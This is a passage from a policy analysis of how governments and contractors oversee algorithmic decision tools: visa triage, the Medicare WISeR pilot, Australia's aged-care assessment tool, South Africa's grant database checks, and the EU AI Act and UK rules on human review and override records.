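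Officers made those 80 decisions, but the tool may still have contributed to them. An officer who knows that software has already removed the easy files may read the rest with more suspicion. IRCC expects officers to approve most of the files they receive, which should make this less likely. A department could test for this effect by adding some unmarked routine files to the officers' pile. If officers refused more of these files than colleagues working through an unsorted pile did, the sorting would have changed their judgment.

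A tool that can only approve applications can also treat people unfairly. If it failed to recognize simple applications from one country as routine, those applicants would wait longer for an officer. A check of the automatic approvals would miss this because those applications would not be among them. The department would have to compare how often the tool sent each group's applications to officers who then approved them without difficulty.

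Automatic approval also complicates retraining, because routine applications no longer get an independent human decision. If engineers use the tool's approvals as labels, the new version will learn from the old one's answers. If they leave the approvals out, it will learn only from the harder cases. Sending a random sample of routine files to officers would help with both the quality check and the retraining.

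### How Medicare's pilot pays its reviewers

The Medicare pilot, known as WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Six technology companies review requests for services that the government considers prone to fraud or misuse. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* requires a clinician to review every refusal of a request for advance approval, but does not require this for approvals.

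Doctors can also treat a patient first and submit the claim afterwards. A clinician then reviews each claim before Medicare pays, whatever the software's answer. If the companies store that answer, they could measure how often clinicians deny claims the software approved and how often they approve claims it did not. The results might not apply to advance requests, though, because doctors choose whether to request approval first and may choose differently for doubtful cases.

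For each qualifying refusal, CMS pays the WISeR company a share of Medicare's average spending on that service in the region, adjusted for the company's quality score. The company gets nothing if a doctor or patient later gets the refusal overturned by resubmitting the request or appealing. By contrast, the contractors that process ordinary Medicare claims are paid based on what their reviews cost, according to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026).

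How strongly this discourages wrongful refusals depends on how many people contest them. Suppose a service costs $5,000 and the company receives 20 percent of the savings, the maximum mentioned in Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny*. If patients and doctors overturn one wrongful refusal in ten, each wrongful refusal still earns the company $900 on average, while a correct approval earns nothing. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that sued for records of the pilot, found that low quality scores reduce payments by only 5 to 10 percent, which would still leave at least $810.

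CMS points to other safeguards. The companies bear the cost of every resubmission and can earn only one payment per patient for a given service, so they have a reason to get the first answer right. CMS also audits their decisions and can demand corrective action, withhold payment or remove a company from the pilot. These measures could deter careless refusals, but most work only if somebody contests the refusal or CMS discovers the mistake.

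CMS plans a "gold card" that would exempt doctors and other providers with good records from advance approval, which could reduce the evidence further. Mondaq's *Medicare's New AI Payment Review Model* explains that providers could qualify through high approval rates. If the software wrongly approves a clinic's weak requests and nobody checks them, those approvals will help the clinic earn its exemption.

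### What the released records show

The records that EFF obtained show problems with the launch. One request went unanswered for 83 days, although companies are supposed to respond within 72 hours. Two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, which handles Washington state, refused more requests than it approved.

CMS noticed some of these problems and, in the first three months, asked at least four of the six companies for information or corrective action plans, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. The requests concerned late responses, technical failures and poor communication with doctors. The law firm Parker Poe (2026) says CMS demanded a corrective plan from Virtix because of missed deadlines, though Healthcare Dive reported that Virtix denied receiving such a plan. A regulator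 can measure lateness from timestamps, but wrongful refusals are much harder to find because someone has to study the medical file.

The number of refusals does not show whether they were correct. CMS chose these services because it suspected that many claims for them were improper. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* cites a government inspector's warning that Medicare spending on one of them, skin substitutes, had risen by nearly 700 percent in two years. If most requests for a service fail the coverage rules, a company that follows the rules will refuse most of them. Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS center that runs the pilot, said it "aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care."

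A low number of refusals can be just as uninformative. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the company for Ohio, told CMS that its software was not ready and that it would approve every request automatically until it was. Under that arrangement, there would be no refusals for clinicians to review or patients to overturn, so the absence of reversals would not show that the software was reliable.

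In May 2026 GAO concluded that the notice announcing the pilot was a rule that the health department should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. The department had argued that the notice was only guidance. GAO reasoned that the new procedures could affect which claims Medicare pays, even though the coverage criteria stay the same. That supports the view that the pilot matters to patients, but GAO did not examine whether the pilot's decisions were right. Senate Democrats tried to end the pilot over the summer but lost a party-line vote.

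### The missing override rate

The most useful figure would be how often clinicians reject a refusal that the software proposes, but no such figure appears to be public. According to Healthcare Dive, members of Congress have asked CMS for a related one, the number of refusals reversed after a doctor discusses the case with a fellow clinician. That number would cover only refusals that had already reached a doctor who objected, not those a clinician stopped beforehand.

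Some accounts of the Texas pilot seem to give an override rate. EFF's lawsuit cites a Washington Post analysis. The sleep medicine association AASM summarizes that analysis as showing an approval rate of 62 percent at first and 84 percent "after human review." Crowell & Moring, a law firm, also says people approved requests that the AI had denied. On that reading, people reversed 22 of every 38 initial denials, or 58 percent.

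But HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* describes the 62 percent as requests approved on the doctor's first try. The other 22 points could include requests approved because the doctor resubmitted them with a missing scan or a clearer note. Those approvals may not show whether the software misread the original file. The Texas company, Cohere Health, also says its technology automates approvals and never denies care. If so, its software does what the Canadian tool does, and passing a request to a clinician is not a recommendation to refuse it.

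Accounts differ on who makes the final decision. An anonymous engineer claimed to Think Global Health that CMS employees decide whether to approve or deny care, but under CMS's published rules the companies' clinicians confirm each refusal. An override rate would mean little until CMS specified whose decisions it was comparing with the software's.

In its complaint, EFF also compares Texas with private Medicare Advantage plans, which approve 92 percent of requests nationally. This is weak evidence of wrongful refusals because the pilot covers a small set of services that CMS selected as suspect, while the private plans' figure covers a different mix of requests.

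### Why a fall in treatment does not show whether patients needed it

The strongest evidence on the pilot's effects concerns how much care patients received. A study by Neprash and Barnett, published in JAMA in October 2026, found that epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0 percent and the other targeted services by 19.5 percent. According to HealthDay, they compared changes in the pilot states between 2024–25 and the first half of 2026 with changes elsewhere over the same period. In the records they used, the fall in injections came to about 110 visits a month, from a baseline of roughly 730.

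The pilot probably caused most of this fall. Comparing changes across states removes the effect of any nationwide decline, and TechTarget reported no significant change in services that did not yet need advance approval. But the 15 percent estimate does not show whether the missing care would have helped patients. If 90 of the 110 missing visits would have been useless, the pilot has spared patients pointless injections and saved public money, but if 90 would have relieved serious pain, it has done a great deal of harm.

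The missing visits do not correspond to refusals, either. Some patients may have been refused, others may still have been waiting for an answer in June, and some doctors may have stopped offering a treatment that now required more paperwork. CBS News describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old rancher in Oklahoma who gets an epidural every quarter. This year he spent 10 hours on the road over two trips to get one injection, and he skipped a third appointment that he considered mere form-filling. If he gave up on his next injection, the data would show one fewer visit, but there would be no refusal for a clinician to review or for him to appeal.

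Researchers would have to examine the medical files of patients who went without the care to find out whether they needed it, including patients whose doctors never requested it. They could look for these patients among people with the same diagnosis and treatment history as those who used to receive the service. They could then judge each case against Medicare's coverage criteria, though they might still disagree about some.

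### When assessors cannot change the result

Australia's home care assessors cannot change the results of the government's Integrated Assessment Tool. Two algorithms in the tool set an older person's funding level and priority in the queue. According to SocialMag's *Aide à domicile*, the assessor can still prepare a support plan and approve some services, but only within the limits set by the result.

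Iain Anderson, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, published a report on October 26, 2026 that found the department's administration of the system unreasonable. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, which relays coverage by The Guardian, lists several of his reasons. The public had no meaningful explanation of how the tool turns an assessor's answers into a result. The consultations the government had cited concerned earlier versions. The department had also not checked that every assessor held the required clinical qualifications. According to Orange City Life, Anderson also concluded that the department had set up legal rules without understanding important parts of them, and might still not understand them.

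SocialMag reports that the Ombudsman did not test whether the tool's results were clinically sound and that he called for an independent clinical evaluation. One family complained that their mother, who has a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of 10 to 11 months despite extensive needs. Her case is a good reason to examine how the tool sets priorities, but it does not show how many other people have waited too long. The Ombudsman's findings show that the department lacks good evidence that the tool works, but they do not include an error rate.

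A reasonable argument for barring overrides is that two people with the same needs should receive the same help, and assessors who can change results may favor clients who argue well or resemble them. The gap that Swedish caseworkers opened between men and women in employment programs gives some support to this worry.

But a locked result guarantees only that the same answers produce the same funding. If one assessor records that a man needs some help to wash and another would have recorded that he needs full help, his funding will depend on which of them assesses him. If the formula gives too little weight to dementia, it will consistently underfund people with dementia. Anderson thought the system failed even by its own standard, since a reasonable person would lack confidence that it was "fair and consistent."

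An agency that prohibits overrides can still collect disagreements by asking assessors to record the funding level they would choose before the software shows its own. Suppose that in 1,000 assessments, assessors choose a higher level than the tool in 150 cases and a lower one in 30. This would not show who was right, and assessors may be more generous when their choice doesn't affect the funding. But if 90 of the 150 clients had dementia, the agency would know to first examine how the formula treats dementia.

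Without such a record, the department has to rely on complaints and reviews, and SocialMag reports that the Ombudsman criticized it for making too little use of complaints to detect faults. The government has promised a new way to review some results, which EconoTimes reported would cover exceptional circumstances and should begin in January 2027. Accounts differ on when the government announced a review procedure. SocialMag gives October 16, while UA.News describes one from July that would let assessors refer mistaken results to the department. UA.News adds that Anderson doubted it would be enough.

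Figures from a review route for exceptional cases would still miss most mistakes. An assessor may not consider a result one level too low exceptional, and a client whose funding is too high is unlikely to ask for a review. Ministers have acknowledged that the system "isn't always getting it right" and say that a separate independent review will report in the first half of 2027. That review could answer the question the Ombudsman left open if it has clinicians assess a random sample of clients without seeing the tool's results.

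### Why an appeal reversal rate is not an error rate

When reviewers cannot change a result, appeals may be the only formal record of disagreement. Agencies and their critics both cite the share of appeals that succeed. The table shows two invented agencies whose appeals succeed at the same rate. In this example, a denial counts as wrong if the papers the agency held at the time showed that the applicant qualified.

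| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Denials | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong denials | 100 | 400 |
| Appeals against wrong denials | 30 | 40 |
| Of these, successful | 27 | 36 |
| Appeals against right denials | 30 | 20 |
| Of these, successful because of new evidence | 12 | 3 |
| All successful appeals | 39 of 60 (65%) | 39 of 60 (65%) |

At Agency A, 10 percent of denials are wrong, compared with 40 percent at Agency B. Their appeal statistics are identical because so few of Agency B's wrongly denied applicants appeal. Perhaps its letters do not explain how to appeal, or its applicants are too ill to do so. Dividing successful appeals by all denials gives 3.9 percent for both agencies, which understates the error rate at each.

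In Agency A, people appeal nearly a third of wrong denials, compared with one in 30 correct ones, so the success rate of appeals is far above the agency's error rate. New evidence raises the success rate further, since 12 of the 39 successful appellants sent documents that the agency had never seen.

The success rate can also change when the agency's decisions do not. Suppose Agency A denies 1,000 people and a charity helps all of them appeal. Ninety of the 100 wrongly denied applicants win, and so do 100 others who find new documents. The success rate drops from 65 to 19 percent. Managers might present the drop as a sign that their decisions have improved, even though the decisions are the same and the charity has helped 63 more wrongly denied people win.

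Plaintiffs suing an American insurer relied on the same kind of figure. According to Mondaq, they claimed that more than 90 percent of denials were overturned on appeal, and cited this as evidence that a tool used in the insurer's Medicare Advantage plans had a high error rate. Such a figure is a good reason to investigate, particularly if the successful patients sent no new evidence. But if only one denied patient in 100 appealed, a 90 percent success rate would be compatible with any error rate from 0.9 to 99.9 percent of denials, even if every reversal corrected a mistake.

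Appeals are more useful for finding out what goes wrong. If 20 successful appellants all had overtime pay, the agency has evidence of a problem with how its income form handles overtime, even if few people appealed.

### Database checks treated as final

Campaigners in South Africa point to a very low success rate for appeals over the Social Relief of Distress grant, which pays R370 a month (about $23) to people with little or no income. Under regulations from 2022, applicants could apply only online, and automated checks of bank accounts and government databases determined whether they had other means. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, explains that the regulations often treated the results of these checks as definitive.

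The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the regulations in court. According to *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026), they argued that the databases had a wrongful exclusion error rate of 33 percent and that the system rejected 99 percent of appeals. These figures come from one side of the lawsuit, but if both are roughly right, an official who saw only the 99 percent could wrongly conclude that nearly every refusal was correct. An appeal that relies on the same database as the original decision will usually repeat its mistakes.

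Daily Maverick (2026) reported that the social development department defended the bank checks as among "the most effective and accurate mechanisms" for establishing an applicant's means. Accurate bank data can still lead to the wrong decision. Gaffley notes that the system could treat any deposit as income, including a temporary loan or money received on someone else's behalf. Suppose a woman's brother sends her money for their mother's funeral. The bank reports the deposit correctly, but she is no better off. A reviewer who could ask her about it might approve the grant, and that override would reveal the flaw in the rule.

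In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria declared the bank and database checks unlawful, along with other parts of the regulations. Judge Leonard Twala also found that the authorities had stayed within budget by using procedural barriers to reduce how many qualifying people received the grant, according to Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* (2026). If he was right, the agency had a financial reason not to look for false denials, much like the companies in the Medicare pilot.

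The number of recipients does not show how many people the checks wrongly excluded. Gaffley reports that recipients fell from 16 million when the grant began to 5.6 million in 2022, while the government estimated the target group at about 18.3 million. Some of the missing people may have found work, some may never have applied under the new rules, and some may have failed a check. As with the missing injections in the United States, the figures do not separate people who no longer needed help from people who needed it and could not get it.

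The government appealed, warning that the High Court's order could cost up to R139 billion a year, according to allAfrica's *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on August 25, 2026, and reserved judgment. *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reported that three months later the department was still waiting for the ruling before finalizing a permanent income support policy.

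## What must agencies record and monitor about disagreements?

Laws on government algorithms often require that a person be able to overrule the system or take a real part in the decision. They are less clear about whether the agency must count disagreements or find out whether the model or the reviewer was right. An agency can therefore comply with a human oversight rule without collecting the evidence it needs to judge its model or its reviewers.

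### The European Union's AI Act

Many duties in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including tools that help public authorities decide who is eligible for essential benefits or examine visa applications. The duties for these tools were due to start on August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to December 2, 2027, because technical standards and national supervisory bodies were running late. For AI in products covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, the new date is August 2, 2028.

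Some agencies will have longer to comply. If an authority puts a high-risk system into service before the duties start for that system, they apply once its design changes significantly, or by August 2, 2030 at the latest. An agency that retrains an older model will have to work out whether it has changed the design or only refreshed the data. It might also delay a useful repair to keep the later deadline.

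The high-risk duties may not apply to other agencies. The amending regulation gives tools that assess applications for public permits and licenses as an example of how bias can arise outside the high-risk group. The agency in the permit example might therefore have no duty under the Act to let reviewers override its model.

The Act divides duties between providers, who develop a system, and deployers, such as agencies, who use it. *Article 14*, on human oversight, which the European Commission reproduces online, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to remain aware of automation bias. Article 26, which activeMind.legal reproduces, requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An arrangement like Australia's, in which assessors cannot change the result, would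 be hard to reconcile with these provisions if the tool counted as high-risk AI.

"Support" could be the most useful word in that list if regulators interpret it to include time, because reviewers who know about automation bias may still be too busy to open the files.

The Act also requires logs, which are records that a system generates automatically. According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose. The minimum is six months unless other laws provide otherwise. In the benefit example, a tax match revealed the applicant's second job a year after the decision. An agency that deleted its logs after six months could no longer check what the model had recommended, so six months would be hard to justify for a system whose mistakes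 take a year to emerge.

An automatic log could also show every recommendation but not what the official finally did, if staff enter the final action in a separate system, as British immigration officials do. *EU AI Act human oversight*, a commentary on the law, treats an unrecorded override as a failure of oversight and links override records to Article 12, the Act's provision on logging. This interpretation is sensible, but it does not bind regulators.

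The same commentary warns that oversight fails if an override has to go to someone more senior. But staff at the Allegheny County hotline skipped about a third of mandatory investigations even though they needed a supervisor's approval to do so, which suggests that the warning is too sweeping.

### Accuracy under the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 15*, the Act's provision on accuracy, requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate throughout their lifecycle. Their instructions for use must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The provision tasks the Commission with encouraging the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but does not set a minimum figure or a method.

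This allows a provider to declare a misleading accuracy figure. If the provider tested the permit model against the agency's final decisions, it would declare an accuracy of 95 percent, although the model is right in only 90 percent of cases. The figure would also describe only the model, while applicants are affected by what the model and the reviewers decide together.

Article 26 requires deployers to monitor how the system operates on the basis of the provider's instructions. An agency must therefore compare recommendations with final decisions if the instructions require it. If they cover only crashes and missing data, the agency could reasonably argue that it has complied without calculating a disagreement rate. An agency that buys a system could avoid this gap by requiring the comparison in the contract.

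Article 26 also requires deployers to pass relevant information to the provider under Article 72, which requires providers to monitor their systems after release. The Commission was going to set a common template for providers' monitoring plans. The 2026 amendment dropped that power to give providers more flexibility, and requires the Commission to publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2, 2027. The Commission could still include override rates and audits of agreements in the template, but providers would be free to use a different one.

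Another duty in Article 26 may help the woman with overtime pay more. If an agency controls a system's input data, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative for its purpose. An online form that records one month's income when the rule covers three months would probably fail this test. The agency could find that fault by comparing the form with the rule, even if no reviewer had overridden a recommendation because of it.

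### The feedback-loop clause

Article 15 also covers systems that "continue to learn" after release. Their developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any remaining feedback loops with suitable measures. The article does not specify these measures, but training on decisions that reviewers made without seeing the system's output would be one.

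It is less clear whether the clause covers an agency that retrains its model once a year. Read narrowly, "continue to learn" describes software that updates itself while in use. That would exclude the permit model, which learns nothing between updates and is replaced when engineers choose. Read broadly, the phrase covers any system that keeps learning from new cases, however often. The broad reading fits the clause's purpose better, because the old model's errors get into the new labels whether the software retrains itself every night or an engineer retrains it once a year.

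Even under the narrow reading, other parts of the Act may apply. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes feedback loops as a cause of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it later receives. A visa model that keeps refusing one kind of applicant might discourage similar people from applying, which would change the mix of applications even if nobody retrained the model. Article 15 requires consistent performance throughout a system's lifecycle, so the provider has a reason to look for such changes.

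The Act also sets quality standards for the data used to train and test high-risk systems. One of its introductory notes, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, warns that historical data can carry biases and mentions feedback loops. For systems that do not learn from data, the standards cover only the data used for testing. This makes sense for a fixed rule about income, because the agency needs good test cases but uses no training labels.

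An agency may need sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, to find out whether reviewers treat similar recommendations differently for different groups. The 2026 amendment allows deployers to use such data to detect and correct bias when strictly necessary, and refers specifically to outputs that influence later inputs. Deployers must restrict access to the data and delete them once they have corrected the bias. The permission also covers systems outside the high-risk group, so the permit agency could use it too. But the amendment states that it does not oblige deployers to look for bias.

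### Meaningful human involvement in Britain

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, as Green notes. An agency could try to avoid this kind of restriction by having an official click "accept" on every recommendation. *Human Oversight* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), rejects the assumption that a decision is not automated if a person supervises the system.

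The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of Britain's version of the GDPR with new provisions, which came fully into force on February 5, 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. When judging whether human involvement is meaningful, the agency must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which is the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, such as their health or reliability.

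In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from generally banning automated decisions, with exceptions, to permitting them with safeguards, and adds that it does not apply retroactively. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. For other significant decisions, an agency may let software alone make the decision if it tells people about the decision and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

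These safeguards apply to approvals as well as refusals. A significant decision is one that has a legal effect on a person or affects them in a similarly significant way, and granting a benefit has a legal effect. A British benefits office that approved simple claims automatically would therefore need the safeguards for those approvals, although few people would use them to contest an approval. A separate part of the Act, on law enforcement, covers only adverse effects.

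The Act has a weaker test for the intelligence services, whose decisions count as entirely automated only if nobody has an *opportunity* to accept, reject or influence them. The permit agency's reviewers can change any recommendation, so none of its 10,000 decisions would be entirely automated under this test. But they accept 6,000 recommendations without opening the file, which hardly seems like meaningful involvement. Under the ordinary British test, those 6,000 applicants would probably be entitled to the safeguards.

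The agency could not identify those applicants from its override rate. To apply the test, it would need to know what the reviewer did in each case, beginning with whether he opened the file.

The Act also lets ministers make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that say when human involvement is or is not meaningful. They could require reviewers to see the original documents, for example, or they could accept a brief look at a summary. An agency's decisions might then move from one legal category to the other even if its staff work as before.

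### The regulator's draft guidance

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) updated its draft guidance on the new law on March 31, 2026. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the guidance will inform a later statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. *Automated decision-making*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, gives May 29 as the closing date for comments and notes that many decisions people regard as automated involve some human intervention. *New ICO guidance on ADM*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, explains that under the draft, a decision falls outside the rules only if human involvement is active rather than tokenistic.

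Organizations first have to identify which step is the real decision. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) warns that a mistake here can lead them to look for human involvement at the wrong point. In its example, a hospital's software sorts patients by how urgent it predicts their conditions are. A doctor will eventually see them, but the sorting is itself an automated decision if nobody is meaningfully involved in it. A benefits office that uses software to order its queue of claims could make the same mistake by pointing to the official who decides each claim months later as its human involvement.

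The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports that organizations apply the idea of meaningful involvement inconsistently. Some of the ICO's evidence comes from recruitment, not government. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* reports that many employers called their tools decision support, although the ICO's evidence suggested that people often had no meaningful part in the decisions.

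*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by LOTI and Shoosmiths for London's public sector, distinguishes two legal functions of human review. Review helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and it can also be a duty in itself. Many decisions outside the rules on solely automated processing still require human review and transparency under other laws.

### How software shapes the record a court sees

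The US Social Security Administration (SSA) requires disability examiners to use the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT) when they first decide a claim. It takes them through the five steps of the legal test in a series of screens with required fields. It then produces a Disability Determination Explanation, which becomes the agency's official account of the decision. Administrative law judges and federal courts rely on this document if the claimant appeals.

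The program organizes the examiner's reasoning and is not a model that recommends approval or denial, but it can affect which disagreements are recorded. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026), an opinion article by a data scientist, argues that the program's screens determine the order in which examiners consider evidence and the options they can choose. If the program has no place to enter a lawful line of reasoning, the explanation will not contain it. A judge will then see a document that looks complete and orderly, with no sign that the examiner might have reasoned differently when working on paper.

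Suppose the benefits office in the overtime example had a similar program, with a required field for the latest month's income and nowhere to enter an average. A reviewer who noticed the payslips could not record the relevant calculation. He might enter $1,900, and the explanation would show that the applicant's income was above the limit. If she appealed, the judge would have no reason to suspect that the reviewer had doubts.

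Talbert's main evidence is that version 9.0 of SSA's eCAT software stopped examiners from inadvertently using Rule 204.00, one of the agency's medical-vocational rules, to decide a claim. SSA did not change the regulation. This shows that a software setting can control how examiners apply a rule. It does not show that the change harmed claimants, and the word "inadvertently" suggests that SSA saw itself as preventing a mistake.

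Required fields can also improve a record. The veterans' court returned cases to the Board of Veterans' Appeals most often because of inadequate explanations, and a program that requires an explanation before examiners can close a case might prevent some of these returns. The danger of required fields is greatest when examiners must choose from a fixed list. A free-text box whose contents go into the official explanation would reduce that danger, if examiners have time to use it.

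Under American law, agencies must usually give public notice and invite comments before adopting a binding rule, but rules about internal organization and procedure are exempt. An agency could argue that a program like eCAT merely organizes its work. Talbert accepts this argument for minor changes to screens and workflow. He would require notice and comment where a system is mandatory, limits lawful reasoning across many cases and shapes the record that courts review. He considers ICE's removal of the "release" recommendation from its detention tool a stronger example than eCAT because it eliminated an outcome rather than a way of reasoning.

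More modestly, he proposes that agencies disclose the software features that restrict examiners' options or shape the official record, without having to publish the source code. Disclosure would help claimants and also researchers who study overrides, because anyone who counts the reasons for disagreement needs to know which reasons the software allowed.

### A power to override and a duty to measure

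The table compares the EU's rules for high-risk systems with the section of the British Act on automated decisions.

| | EU AI Act | *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, section 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Power to override | Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output | People can obtain human intervention in solely automated decisions |
| Meaningful review | Overseers need competence, training, authority and support | Without meaningful human involvement, a decision is solely automated |
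| Logs | Deployers keep automatic logs for at least six months | No requirement |
| Accuracy | Providers declare it, and deployers monitor the system under the instructions | No requirement |
| Feedback | Developers must limit feedback loops in systems that continue to learn | No requirement |

An agency cannot ignore these subjects just because the British column has gaps. The ICO's draft requires an impact assessment where automated decisions are likely to put people at high risk, and it warns that errors such as out-of-date data can quickly affect large numbers of people. But section 80 itself does not require an agency to count overrides, publish the override rate or test reviewers with blind decisions, and neither does Article 15 of the AI Act, although that article covers accuracy.

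Other governments have also focused on who makes the decision. Green reports that the 2021 version of Canada's rules required human intervention and a final human decision when federal agencies used high-risk systems. A 2020 Washington State law allowed agencies to use facial recognition in some circumstances if high-impact decisions received meaningful human review. An agency could meet requirements like these on paper by assigning a reviewer to every case, without learning what the reviewers changed.

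The permit agency could keep its present system and go a long way toward meeting the EU's standards by training its reviewers, giving them authority over every decision, keeping its logs for six months and getting an honest accuracy figure of 90 percent from the provider. It would still make 860 wrong decisions, partly because reviewers leave most files unread. A regulator might object that reviewers with so little time lack the necessary support, but would first need to know how many files the reviewers open. As evidence of oversight, the IAPP recommends naming a reviewer, stating the limits of that person's authority and recording what happens when the system behaves abnormally, which is more practical than a staff chart. But that record would not cover a model that wrongly refuses overtime workers every day, because those refusals are its normal behavior.

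Legal tests of human involvement can also discourage agencies from measuring how well their reviewers catch errors. Suppose a British agency has always treated its model as decision support. If it tests its reviewers with blind decisions and finds that they normally let most of the model's errors through, it has evidence that many of its decisions lacked meaningful human involvement. It may then owe thousands of people safeguards it never provided. A cautious lawyer might advise against running the test. A legal duty to run such tests would remove the option of avoiding them, and a regulator could encourage them by giving agencies time to correct the problems they find.

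Some of the clearest measurement requirements come from older benefit programs, such as American unemployment and disability insurance, rather than from laws about AI. These programs check the quality of a sample of final decisions, however they were made. If an agency also stored the model's recommendation for each sampled case, it could use the same checks to estimate the error rates of both the model and its reviewers at little extra cost.

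### Publishing override rates and setting targets

Publication would let outsiders check an agency's claims about human oversight. In the Medicare pilot, a published table of the software's recommendations and the final decisions, with clear definitions, would have settled how often people overturned them.

A single published percentage could do more harm than good. Reviewers reversed 40 percent of the denials that the benefit agency's model recommended, and those reversals made up 4 percent of all applications. Critics of the model might cite the first figure, while officials defending it might cite the second. Publishing detailed figures by type of case could also help dishonest applicants find the types that reviewers rarely question.

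Targets are riskier because they give reviewers a reason to change their decisions. Suppose the permit agency worries that its 5 percent disagreement rate is too low and tells reviewers to reach 10 percent. They could read 80 percent of the files instead of 40, which would reduce wrong decisions from 860 to 720. Or they could keep reading 40 percent and reverse another 500 recommendations at random among the unread files. This would correct about 50 errors but create 450 new ones, bringing the total to 1,260 wrong decisions. The agency would report meeting its target either way, even though the second approach produces more wrong decisions than the 1,000 the model would make alone.

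A maximum would create the opposite pressure. If the agency told reviewers to keep disagreement below 3 percent, they could comply most easily by opening fewer than a quarter of the files. Reviewers who felt strongly about a case could keep their disagreement from being counted by changing the model's inputs, as some American pretrial officers did. Managers could lower the rate by having the tool leave more cases to staff without a recommendation, as ICE's tool did.

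Publishing individual reviewers' disagreement rates could have similar effects, even without a formal target. A reviewer who handles complicated files will probably disagree with the model more often than a colleague with simple ones, and chance alone can produce large differences over a few hundred cases. Staff who expect to be ranked may try to stay near the average, which would make their decisions less independent.

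Publishing audited error rates avoids some of these problems, because reviewers cannot improve an honest audit result by adding or withholding overrides at random. But an accuracy target can distort the audit. The Board of Veterans' Appeals reported accuracy above 90 percent for years by counting only clear mistakes. An agency could reduce both risks by publishing the full table of decisions with independent audit results, without setting a target for either.

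Regulators can see records of individual reviewers without those records becoming public. Under the amended AI Act, national bodies that protect fundamental rights can ask the authority that supervises AI systems for documentation created or maintained under the Act when they need it for their work. That authority can obtain it from the provider or the agency if necessary. An equality body that suspected reviewers of questioning denials for some groups but not others could use this power to check, if the agency had kept both the recommendation and the final decision in each case.
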